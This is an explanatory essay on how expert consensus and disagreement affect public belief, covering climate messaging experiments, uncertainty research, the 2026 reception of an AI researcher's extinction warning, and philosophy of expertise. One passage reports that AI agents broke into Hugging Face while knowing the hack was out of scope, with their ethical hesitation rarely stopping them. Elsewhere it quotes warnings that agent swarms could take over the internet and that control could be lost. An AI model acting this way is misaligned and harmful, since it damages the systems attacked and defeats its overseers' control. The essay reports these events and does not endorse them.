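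In the 2019 experiment, conservatives started with lower estimates of the consensus than liberals did and raised them more. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists also moved at least as far as others, mainly because they had more to correct. Dan Kahan, who studies science communication at Yale Law School, has argued that people accept or reject expert opinion according to their group's values. If so, a consensus message could drive conservatives further from the scientific view, the opposite of what happened in these studies.

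Deryugina and Shurchkov found similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives, though their groups were too small to reveal modest differences. These experiments are good evidence that consensus messages do not usually backfire among conservatives. But if a message moves liberals and conservatives by similar amounts, the gap between their beliefs stays about the same.

People can also accept the message without trusting its source. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment, 65% of those who read the figures doubted that the figures represented all scientists with relevant knowledge. Most of the doubters thought the survey had asked the wrong scientists. A control group expected no large difference between scientists who published in top journals and other knowledgeable scientists, so some of the doubters may have been looking for a reason to keep their opinion.

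The effect may also fade. Six months later, Deryugina and Shurchkov questioned 747 of their participants again. The remaining effects on the two beliefs were about half the original size, but the group was so small that chance could explain them. They calculated that a reliable answer would have required 2,600 people for one belief and 5,200 for the other. Other studies cited in the 27-country paper still found an effect on perceived consensus after days or weeks.

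Kahan also doubts that experimental results carry over to ordinary life, where people hear competing messages and talk to others who share their politics. He pointed out that years of publicity about the consensus had changed little. Van der Linden's team replied that misinformation had cancelled much of the benefit, and that Americans had become more aware of the consensus since 2010. That growing awareness is encouraging, but it can't show what the messages achieved, because many other things changed in those years.

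### What people infer about the scientists

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tested several levels of agreement instead of comparing people shown one message with people shown none. The study asked 2,545 Americans to imagine surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, people rated their own belief in that claim and how skilled and biased they thought the scientists were.

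Among the 847 people who read nothing else about the scientists, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each extra percentage point of agreement. An increase in agreement from 50% to 99% would therefore raise belief by about 12 points. Each person answered for all five levels of agreement, which draws attention to the number and may exaggerate the effect of seeing a single figure in the news.

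High agreement can mean that skilled scientists have independently reached the right answer, or that biased scientists are siding with one another. On average, people rated scientists as both more skilled and more biased as agreement increased. Beliefs about the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect of agreement on climate belief in this study, but 40% and 9% in two further samples, so their importance is uncertain.

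For 26% of participants, more agreement tended to reduce belief. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% became less convinced, but that step should change belief by only half a point on average, and people moving a slider can easily be off by that much. Such imprecision is less likely to explain the 26%, because that figure covers the whole range from 50% to 99% agreement.

Other participants first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science. This raised their belief by about 2.4 points at any given level of agreement, as much as a ten-point increase in agreement would. A paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect. Explaining how scientists know something may therefore help as much as reporting that more of them agree.

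### Small minorities and false balance

Contrarians receive more media attention than their research would suggest, so it matters how a few dissenters affect public opinion. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) tested this on 1,000 Americans. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume near-complete agreement unless told otherwise.

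This result and those of the gateway experiments seem to conflict, but both make sense if people compare the news with what they had assumed. In the gateway experiments, Americans greatly underestimated agreement about climate change, and being told it was 97% slightly increased their support. News of 90% agreement would disappoint someone who expected scientists to agree, but reassure someone who had heard years of argument about the climate and expected about two thirds to agree.

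News coverage can make experts seem divided without stating anything false, by giving two sides equal room when expert opinion is lopsided. This is called false balance. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether an accurate count of experts protects people against it. Everyone in his experiments saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and some also read one comment from each side.

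People who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall, and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. On the issues with a strong consensus, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. They had also been shown the correct numbers, so adding a figure such as 97% to a balanced article may not undo these effects.

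Deliberate misinformation can also lower people's estimates of scientific agreement. An experiment published in 2017 showed people the Oregon Petition, whose thousands of signatories include very few climatologists. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change raised estimates by about 20 percentage points when shown alone, and the petition alone lowered them by about 9. People who saw both ended up almost where they had started. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a newer study in which misinformation lowered perceived consensus, and with it belief in climate change and support for action.

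### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

Scientists can be uncertain without disagreeing with one another. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, distinguish four ways of presenting uncertainty to the public:

- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflict between their findings.
- Technical uncertainty is a range or a probability, such as 7 to 15 centimetres or a 65% chance.
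- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap, as when a report says that more research is needed.
- Scientific uncertainty is the general possibility that future discoveries will change what scientists now think.

A review of 48 articles and book chapters covered 68 experiments and almost 39,000 participants. Most of the negative effects came from experiments on consensus uncertainty, which never had a positive effect. For example, people who read contradictory findings in health news found the research less credible and were less willing to follow the advice. Uncertainty expressed as ranges or probabilities had only positive effects or none.

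The review counted how many experiments found significant effects but did not combine the effect sizes. That method can make a small but frequent effect look important. In an earlier experiment of their own, *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (2019), Gustafson and Rice tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, using messages about climate change, dangerous machinery and labels on genetically modified food. Most of the wordings had no significant effect on people's beliefs, their intentions or how credible they found the message. Disagreement about climate change was an exception, with a small negative effect.

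*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the effect sizes from 43 articles. News of disagreement made people's attitudes towards the subject of the message, such as a treatment or a technology, less favourable (d = −0.12). If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 45% of the people who read about disagreement would have a more favourable attitude than the midpoint of the control group, compared with 50% of the control group itself. Disagreement did not affect how credible people found the message or its source.

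Guo and colleagues also found that ranges and probabilities slightly worsened attitudes (d = −0.15), which contradicts the earlier review, so there is little basis for saying that disagreement does more harm than a numerical range. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly improved credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis of 28 studies, found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Experts therefore have little reason to hide uncertainty to protect their reputation, although being open about it may make people slightly less favourable towards their recommendations.

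### Nuclear power and beneficial AI

Scientists are rarely near-unanimous outside a few well-studied subjects, so the effect of weaker majorities needs testing too. A 2026 paper describes an experiment with about 1,600 Americans. Those told that 65% of scientists favour building more nuclear power raised their estimates of scientific support by about nine points more than those shown a figure for one of the political parties. More conservative participants raised their estimates less, unlike in the climate experiments.

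Attitudes did not change as the gateway model predicts. People with larger increases in perceived agreement were on the whole more favourable to nuclear power, but in the researchers' test of the full chain, these increases were linked to less trust in science and less favourable views. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad about having guessed wrong. Every group in the experiment saw a figure, so it is weak evidence of a backfire. It does show that people can learn what most scientists think without coming to agree with them.

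The closest test on AI concerned its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages led participants to perceive more agreement among scientists. Participants who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to tell others about it through these beliefs and hope.

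The effects on support were indirect, as in the climate research, so the same doubt about cause applies. They came through hope, rather than through worry as in the climate model. A message about catastrophe would have to work through fear or concern, and people who feel threatened may look for reasons to reject the message.

### Applying the results to AI catastrophe

None of these experiments varied what participants were told about how many experts agree on AI catastrophe, so applying the results to that question takes some guesswork. The most important difference from climate change is that AI researchers do disagree about extinction. Telling people so is accurate, even if it makes them less willing to support action, whereas telling them that climate scientists are evenly divided about the cause of warming misinforms them.

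Researchers call a drop in belief or support a "negative effect", whether or not people believed too much to begin with. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone ought to become less certain on learning how many experts doubt it, while someone who thinks no serious expert is worried ought to become more concerned on hearing the survey results. The same accurate message could therefore push these two people in opposite directions, and the average change would hide both shifts.

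Orchinik and colleagues tested no level of agreement below 50%, so their results don't show how people respond when only a minority of experts shares a concern. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% to 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. A share that size could reassure people if they treat the question as a vote, but it could also alarm them, since few would board a plane if 40% of engineers saw at least a 10% chance of a crash. Climate experiments don't show which reaction is more common, because they tested agreement on a fact rather than experts' estimates of a danger.

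Equal coverage of both sides is also less misleading about AI risk than about the cause of warming. It can still misrepresent expert opinion if a journalist picks one guest who puts the risk near zero and another who puts it at 99%, because many researchers' estimates lie in between. Koehler's results suggest that vivid quotations from two such guests could influence readers more than an accurate summary of the survey in the same article.

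Most people have had less time to form loyalties about AI than about climate change, so new information may move them further. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment on AI's environmental impact in which a single positive message reduced Americans' support for regulating AI. The message did not mention expert agreement, but the result shows how easily opinions about AI policy can shift. Both warnings and reassurances about AI might therefore have more effect than their climate equivalents.

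A consensus message about AI can be accurate if it concerns a claim on which researchers agree, such as that AI safety research should get more priority, which 70% supported in 2023. That figure is close to the level of agreement in the nuclear power experiment and well below the 97% in most climate messages, so the message might have little effect on the public. It has the advantage of addressing policy directly, but Deryugina and Shurchkov's readers did not change their policy views when they learned what scientists thought about policy.

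Writers can also present the same survey as a disagreement or as a range of estimates. They could write "Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction," which leaves out how worried the experts are, or "Half of the researchers surveyed gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance, and many gave it far less," which shows both the disagreement and its size. In the climate experiment, exact figures changed beliefs, while a vague statement about scientists' views did not. Researchers could test the two AI sentences by showing each to a random half of a sample and asking readers how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they want governments to do.

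## How AI warnings from a divided field have been received

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within a week, the heads of America's leading AI companies had called for slower development and President Trump had called the danger a hoax.

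### What Coxon claimed and who agreed

In his most widely quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that his colleagues developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that executives express more fear in private than in the press. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about the future because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

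Several well-placed researchers confirmed what he had written about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk at above 10% over the next ten years and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was speaking in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

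Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his view that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it" and "most people could die" as a result. Zeteo reported that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction.

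These researchers supported Coxon, but they did not all make the same claim. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Christiano's prediction depends on someone building superintelligence before alignment improves. A person could accept Hubinger's estimate or Christiano's prediction and still think Coxon's date far too early. Hubinger's figure is also well above the typical view in the field. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within the next 100 years was 5%.

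The replies show that some senior researchers are frightened, but not how many. Any of the companies could easily check Marks's claim about seniority by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the answers by rank.

### Experts who rejected the warning

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert published one of the more detailed replies on the website Interconnects. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks people should debate the chance of smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He doubts that self-improving AI will advance as fast as company researchers expect. In his view, models are already superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but have "massive limitations" in intuition and creativity, and people still have to organise the work and allocate computing power. Lambert concedes that many of these researchers have forecast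 AI's progress better than he has, but thinks they are wrong about what comes next.

One reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without any self-improvement. The reader quoted outside investigators who found that the agents knew the hack was "out of scope" and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this rarely limited what they did. The objection is a good argument against the view that loss of control requires self-improving AI. It does little to undermine Lambert's view of extinction, because a break-in at one company is far less severe than human extinction.

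Lambert defended Coxon's sincerity and criticised people who had attacked him personally. Yann LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Other critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to get regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

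### How officials dismissed it

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded on 10 September. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he described a "doom loop" in which people imagine mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and attributed the alarm to "fear of data centers, fear of change". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce any harm. Michael has his own quarrel with Anthropic, having helped lead talks with the company about its safeguards on military use of AI. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

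Trump responded four days later in six social media posts. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as calling the fear of AI "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports his claim that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election season.

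| Who rejected or played down the warning | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Motive (a conspiracy), cost to the industry, rivalry with China |
| David Sacks | Motive (a funded and coordinated campaign) |
| Emil Michael | Psychology (fear of change), and confidence in markets and cooperation |
| Yann LeCun | Substance (preventable accidents) and motive (an agenda) |
| Nathan Lambert | Substance (limits on self-improvement) |

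None of these reasons is that experts disagree, though the officials could have quoted LeCun, who has won the Turing Award, as Hinton has. The closest Trump came to citing an expert was during a live interview, when he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the technology well, but his company would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down.

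The accusations about motive also contradict one another. If the warnings are meant to make money, the companies must expect to gain from the response, yet Trump says regulation would ruin them. Both claims could be true only if the companies wanted mild rules and misjudged what they would get. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. AI stocks fell after the company heads called for a slowdown. Both facts count against a simple profit motive, though they don't show that the warnings are correct.

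The objection based on rivalry with China is different, because it would apply even if the danger were real. Trump has made this argument more consistently than he has called the danger a hoax. In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", but added that he did not want the country to come second.

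### What companies and governments did

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and said that safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at Google and xAI also agreed within a day. Microsoft published a code of conduct under which AI models should remain subordinate to people.

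Coxon's posts were only part of the cause. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 1,100 employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The resignation brought public attention to a debate already well under way inside the companies.

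Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both Anthropic and OpenAI would rather slow down together than race. If either slows down alone, it loses customers and investors to the other. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and both end up racing although neither prefers it. On this account, even complete agreement about the danger would not be enough to slow development, because the companies would also need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down.

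Governments mostly responded with statements and meetings. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had recently proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators, but Congress appeared deadlocked over AI. The British Cabinet Office said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries and companies to act, and the Security Council planned a meeting on AI for the following week.

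That weekend, China's minister of state security also published a warning that foreign powers could use AI to threaten the country's social order. He singled out the hacking abilities of two American models. A government that fears its rivals' AI may want to limit that AI, but it also has a reason to build its own faster.

### What the public thinks

Polls had found widespread fear of AI long before Coxon resigned. The table compares surveys by YouGov, YouGov (2025) for Yahoo, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) and King's College London (2026). It also includes a survey for the magazine The Argument that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

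| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025 | 2,519 US adults | How risky AI is for society | 48.6% very or extremely risky |
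| King's College London, April 2026 | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over | Agreement with "I am afraid of AI" | 41% agreed |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Nearly half of Americans were already concerned in the 2023 poll, which came before the extinction statement that May, the field's best-known joint warning. The later results do not show a trend, because the polls differed in their questions and samples. The share who thought the worst outcome likely was 53% in October 2025 and 27% in June 2026, but one poll asked about destroying humanity, which could mean the collapse of civilisation, and the other about extinction. One sampled all adults and the other registered voters.

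Fear of extinction also has little connection with how people rank political issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so but did not name AI, which leaves 2% who did both. Roughly two thirds of the voters who named AI therefore did not think it likely to cause extinction and were presumably worried about something else, possibly jobs. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

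The public is more worried about AI in general than experts are. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through conferences. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. But similar shares of the two groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

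Pew's experts included many people who build or sell AI, and the question was not about catastrophe. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the public gets its general mood about AI from the experts. Having worked in the technology industry also seems to make little difference to the fear of extinction. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, 41% said yes, as did 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry.

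Less is known about people who advise on policy. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of 111 national security practitioners put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered a reason for concern. Each person's estimate was compared with their own standard, so someone who saw a 1% chance and considered 1% a reason for concern would count. This is a sensible approach because officials prepare for many disasters they consider unlikely. But with only 111 people, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

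Pollsters have often asked Americans how many climate scientists agree about global warming. Polls asking the public how many AI experts expect a catastrophe, or whether the experts agree at all, are hard to find. Without such polls, nobody can say whether the public knows that experts are divided and is worried anyway, or is unaware of the division.

### Whether disagreement weakens a warning

The public does not seem to simply accept a warning when experts agree and ignore it when experts disagree. Nearly half of Americans worried about extinction from AI although researchers were divided, and Trump dismissed climate change and AI catastrophe in much the same words although only climate change has an expert consensus behind it.

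Disagreement among experts might still lower public concern without removing it. If every prominent AI researcher had backed Coxon, perhaps 60% of Americans would be worried instead of 45% or so. The polls can't rule this out. Their results on AI and extinction differ by 26 percentage points, apparently in large part because of wording, and that variation could easily hide a small effect. In experiments, news of disagreement has usually had a small effect or none.

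People can also fear an outcome without an expert consensus that it will happen. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 34% chose climate change. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but they have no consensus that the warming will wipe humanity out. The respondents may have been thinking of news about floods and fires, or of extinction in general, rather than scientists' conclusions.

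Comparing Coxon's resignation with earlier ones gives somewhat better evidence than comparing AI with the climate, because the field was divided each time. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given similar warnings without getting the same response. The split therefore can't explain why people ignored the earlier warnings and noticed this one. Martin points to the Hugging Face break-in, new reports of people trying to use AI for bioweapons research, and the growing number of people who use AI. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to Lambert.

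But Coxon's warning also had unusually visible support. Within hours, senior colleagues had said publicly that he was right, and the writer Cal Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation. Readers who saw one insider after another agree may have thought the whole field did. If so, apparent agreement helped spread the warning, even though experts were as divided as before. That would fit the idea that people respond to the agreement they perceive, but the replies appeared alongside the news coverage, so their separate effect is unknown.

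Who gives a warning also matters. Most climate scientists work at universities or public institutes, not fossil fuel companies, whereas Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked for a company that sells the technology they feared. That experience makes them better informed than outsiders about unreleased models, and a warning that could hurt one's own employer is more credible than one that could help it. But their ties to the company also make it easier to believe the accusation that their warnings are marketing. A reader who distrusts AI companies could dismiss a unanimous warning from their staff as easily as a divided one.

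In the United States, partisanship is probably the largest difference between how climate warnings and AI warnings have been received. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that AI will end humanity, a gap of nine points. The questions are different, but the Wisconsin researchers also describe AI as "not a polarized issue". Climate change became polarised over decades of organised opposition and party conflict. Trump's posts accusing Democrats of stoking the panic could push AI in the same direction.

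Consensus may also matter more in formal decisions than in speeches. Trump could call global warming a scam without legal risk, but when his administration repealed the endangerment finding, it dropped the contrarian report and relied mainly on legal arguments. There is no comparable official finding on AI catastrophe, so an administration that rejects the danger has nothing to repeal and no scientific record to answer in court.

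## What non-experts can conclude when experts disagree

People who cannot check the evidence on climate change or AI risk still have to decide how far to trust those who can. Near-unanimity among specialists is usually a good reason to believe them, but specialists can also agree because they work for the same employer or have made the same mistake. When specialists disagree, some opinions are still better than others, and non-experts may have to act before the disagreement is resolved.

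### Choosing between rival experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, names five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose reasonably between two specialists who contradict each other: the arguments each one gives, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and similar judgments by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether the steps in a technical argument are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a quick, polished reply may only come from practice at debating. In the dispute over sea level, Curry defended a claim about the average of US tide gauges with a paper about individual gauges. A careful reader could spot the mismatch without being able to test either claim.

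As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs. Researchers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of their studies, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. If only one of two rival experts has such an interest, that is a reason to trust the other. This test helps little with AI, where nearly everyone prominent in the dispute has money, a career or a reputation at stake.

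Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Only a specialist can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Climate scientists have passed a test of this kind, since surface temperatures have risen roughly as they projected.

For AI, track records help only with claims that can be checked soon. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. Nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction, and a year without disaster is only weak evidence against an estimate of 10% risk over a decade.

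### Why numbers need independence

Goldman also shows when counting experts is misleading. A novice who learns that an expert believes a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by this ratio:

chance the expert would believe it if true ÷ chance the expert would believe it if false

Suppose the novice starts at even odds, and the expert is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that the expert believes it raises the novice's odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same belief independently, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

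But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the second would have agreed even if the claim were false. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 75%. The same is true of someone who copies the first expert only 80% of the time, if they are no more likely to do so when the claim is true. A guru with a thousand devoted followers therefore counts as one expert. A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder might have noticed the first expert's mistake.

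In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's general principle is false and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add some evidence about a teacher if, for example, they compared several before choosing that one.

By Goldman's reasoning, the 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are much weaker evidence than 1,386 independent judgments would be. Many of the signatories work at the same few companies, where they see similar results and talk to one another. The signatures are still stronger evidence than one person's judgment, because the companies compete and their staff could have noticed different problems.

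### When agreement reflects knowledge

Scientists who divide up the work and rely on one another's results often do better than people working alone, so complete independence is the wrong ideal. Miller makes this objection to Goldman in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) and argues instead that agreement is evidence for a claim when knowledge is the best explanation of why the group agrees.

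Experts can also agree for bad reasons. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have ruled out bacteria, and researchers believed the stomach was too acidic for them. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

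Experts can also hide their disagreements. In a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists presented a united view of radiation although they disagreed about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller gives three conditions that make it less likely that a consensus is explained by something other than knowledge: the experts share basic standards of evidence and mean the same things by their key terms, several lines of evidence appear to agree, and the group is socially diverse. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, backed by several kinds of research. Anyone who learned that tobacco companies had funded all of the research would have a better explanation for the agreement than knowledge.

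The agreement that humans are the main cause of recent warming does well by these standards. Temperature records, evidence from ancient climates and well-tested physics all support it. Researchers in many countries and with different funders have reached the same conclusion, including Muller, who once doubted it. Some surveys used loose wording, but the IPCC's "dominant cause" is clear enough. The main doubt is about diversity, and it depends on whether Curry is right that the field puts pressure on dissenters.

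AI researchers have no consensus on catastrophe, but the conditions for trusting a consensus can also be used to judge smaller groups that do agree. Most AI safety leaders chose their field because the same arguments about AI risk had persuaded them, so their agreement adds little to those arguments. Agreement among a panel of sceptics also adds little if they all reason from how rarely anything has threatened humanity. Neither side has an accepted standard for turning laboratory tests of today's models into a probability of extinction.

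### When dissent does harm

A few dissenters can make a consensus more credible. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) cites Finnur Dellsén's argument that unanimity is suspicious because coercion or groupthink would explain it better than knowledge would. But dissent can waste scientists' time and frighten them away from a subject.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, try to identify the harmful kind. They reject motive as a test, even for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that they say offered $10,000 for results contradicting the IPCC. Good scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can lead researchers to try more approaches. Motives are also hard to prove. Biddle and Leuschner instead propose four conditions that together are enough to make dissent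 harmful to science:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- The research avoids false alarms that would hurt producers, at the cost of missing dangers to the public.
- The producers and the public are largely different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the problem. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some industry researchers used a strain of rat that was unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. That choice reduced the chance of a false alarm but raised the chance of missing a real danger, and it violated a standard of toxicology.

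Biddle and Leuschner's main climate example is the "hockey stick", a graph published in 1998 by Michael Mann and two colleagues showing a sharp recent rise in temperature after centuries of smaller changes. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that bad data and a statistical choice had produced the shape. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the critics had discarded a real pattern as noise. In 2005 Joe Barton, who headed a committee of the US House of Representatives, demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to get legal advice and lost research time.

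The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. Politicians had used the criticism to put pressure on scientists, but part of it was correct. In 2006 a National Research Council panel agreed that Mann's statistical method could distort the shape of such graphs, though it found little effect on the main result.

Cases like this support de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. The two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, as when one group sees a signal and the other sees noise. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, work against the interests of drug companies. The conditions about producers would therefore miss some of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. This limits the test's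 usefulness, although Biddle and Leuschner did not claim that it covers every case.

Other criteria for judging dissent have problems too. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) reject the two main ones, which require dissenters to respond to criticism and to share some standards with their opponents. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) drops the conditions about dissent's consequences and dissenters' motives, and attributes detrimental dissent to skewed research combined with effective publicity.

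Miller (2021) tries to rescue the original idea by calling dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, would spread the risks of error unfairly, or relies on unworkable standards of evidence. An industry researcher relied on such standards when testing whether genetically modified corn harmed ladybirds. In one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for them.

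Fairness is harder to judge, because people who disagree about a danger also disagree about whom a mistake would hurt. Miller recommends relying on the view that is more likely to reflect knowledge, but identifying that view is the problem the novice started with.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann had already called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous" in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, and Miller accepts that it may often be unwise. Outsiders don't need to target anyone, but they have good reason to discount a study that breaks a standard, as the shortened ladybird experiment did, whatever they think of the person who did it.

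### Whether AI risk sceptics are "deniers"

Calling someone a denier implies that they reject something well established. The label suits a person who says the planet has not warmed. It is less clear whether it suits LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction through AI at effectively zero.

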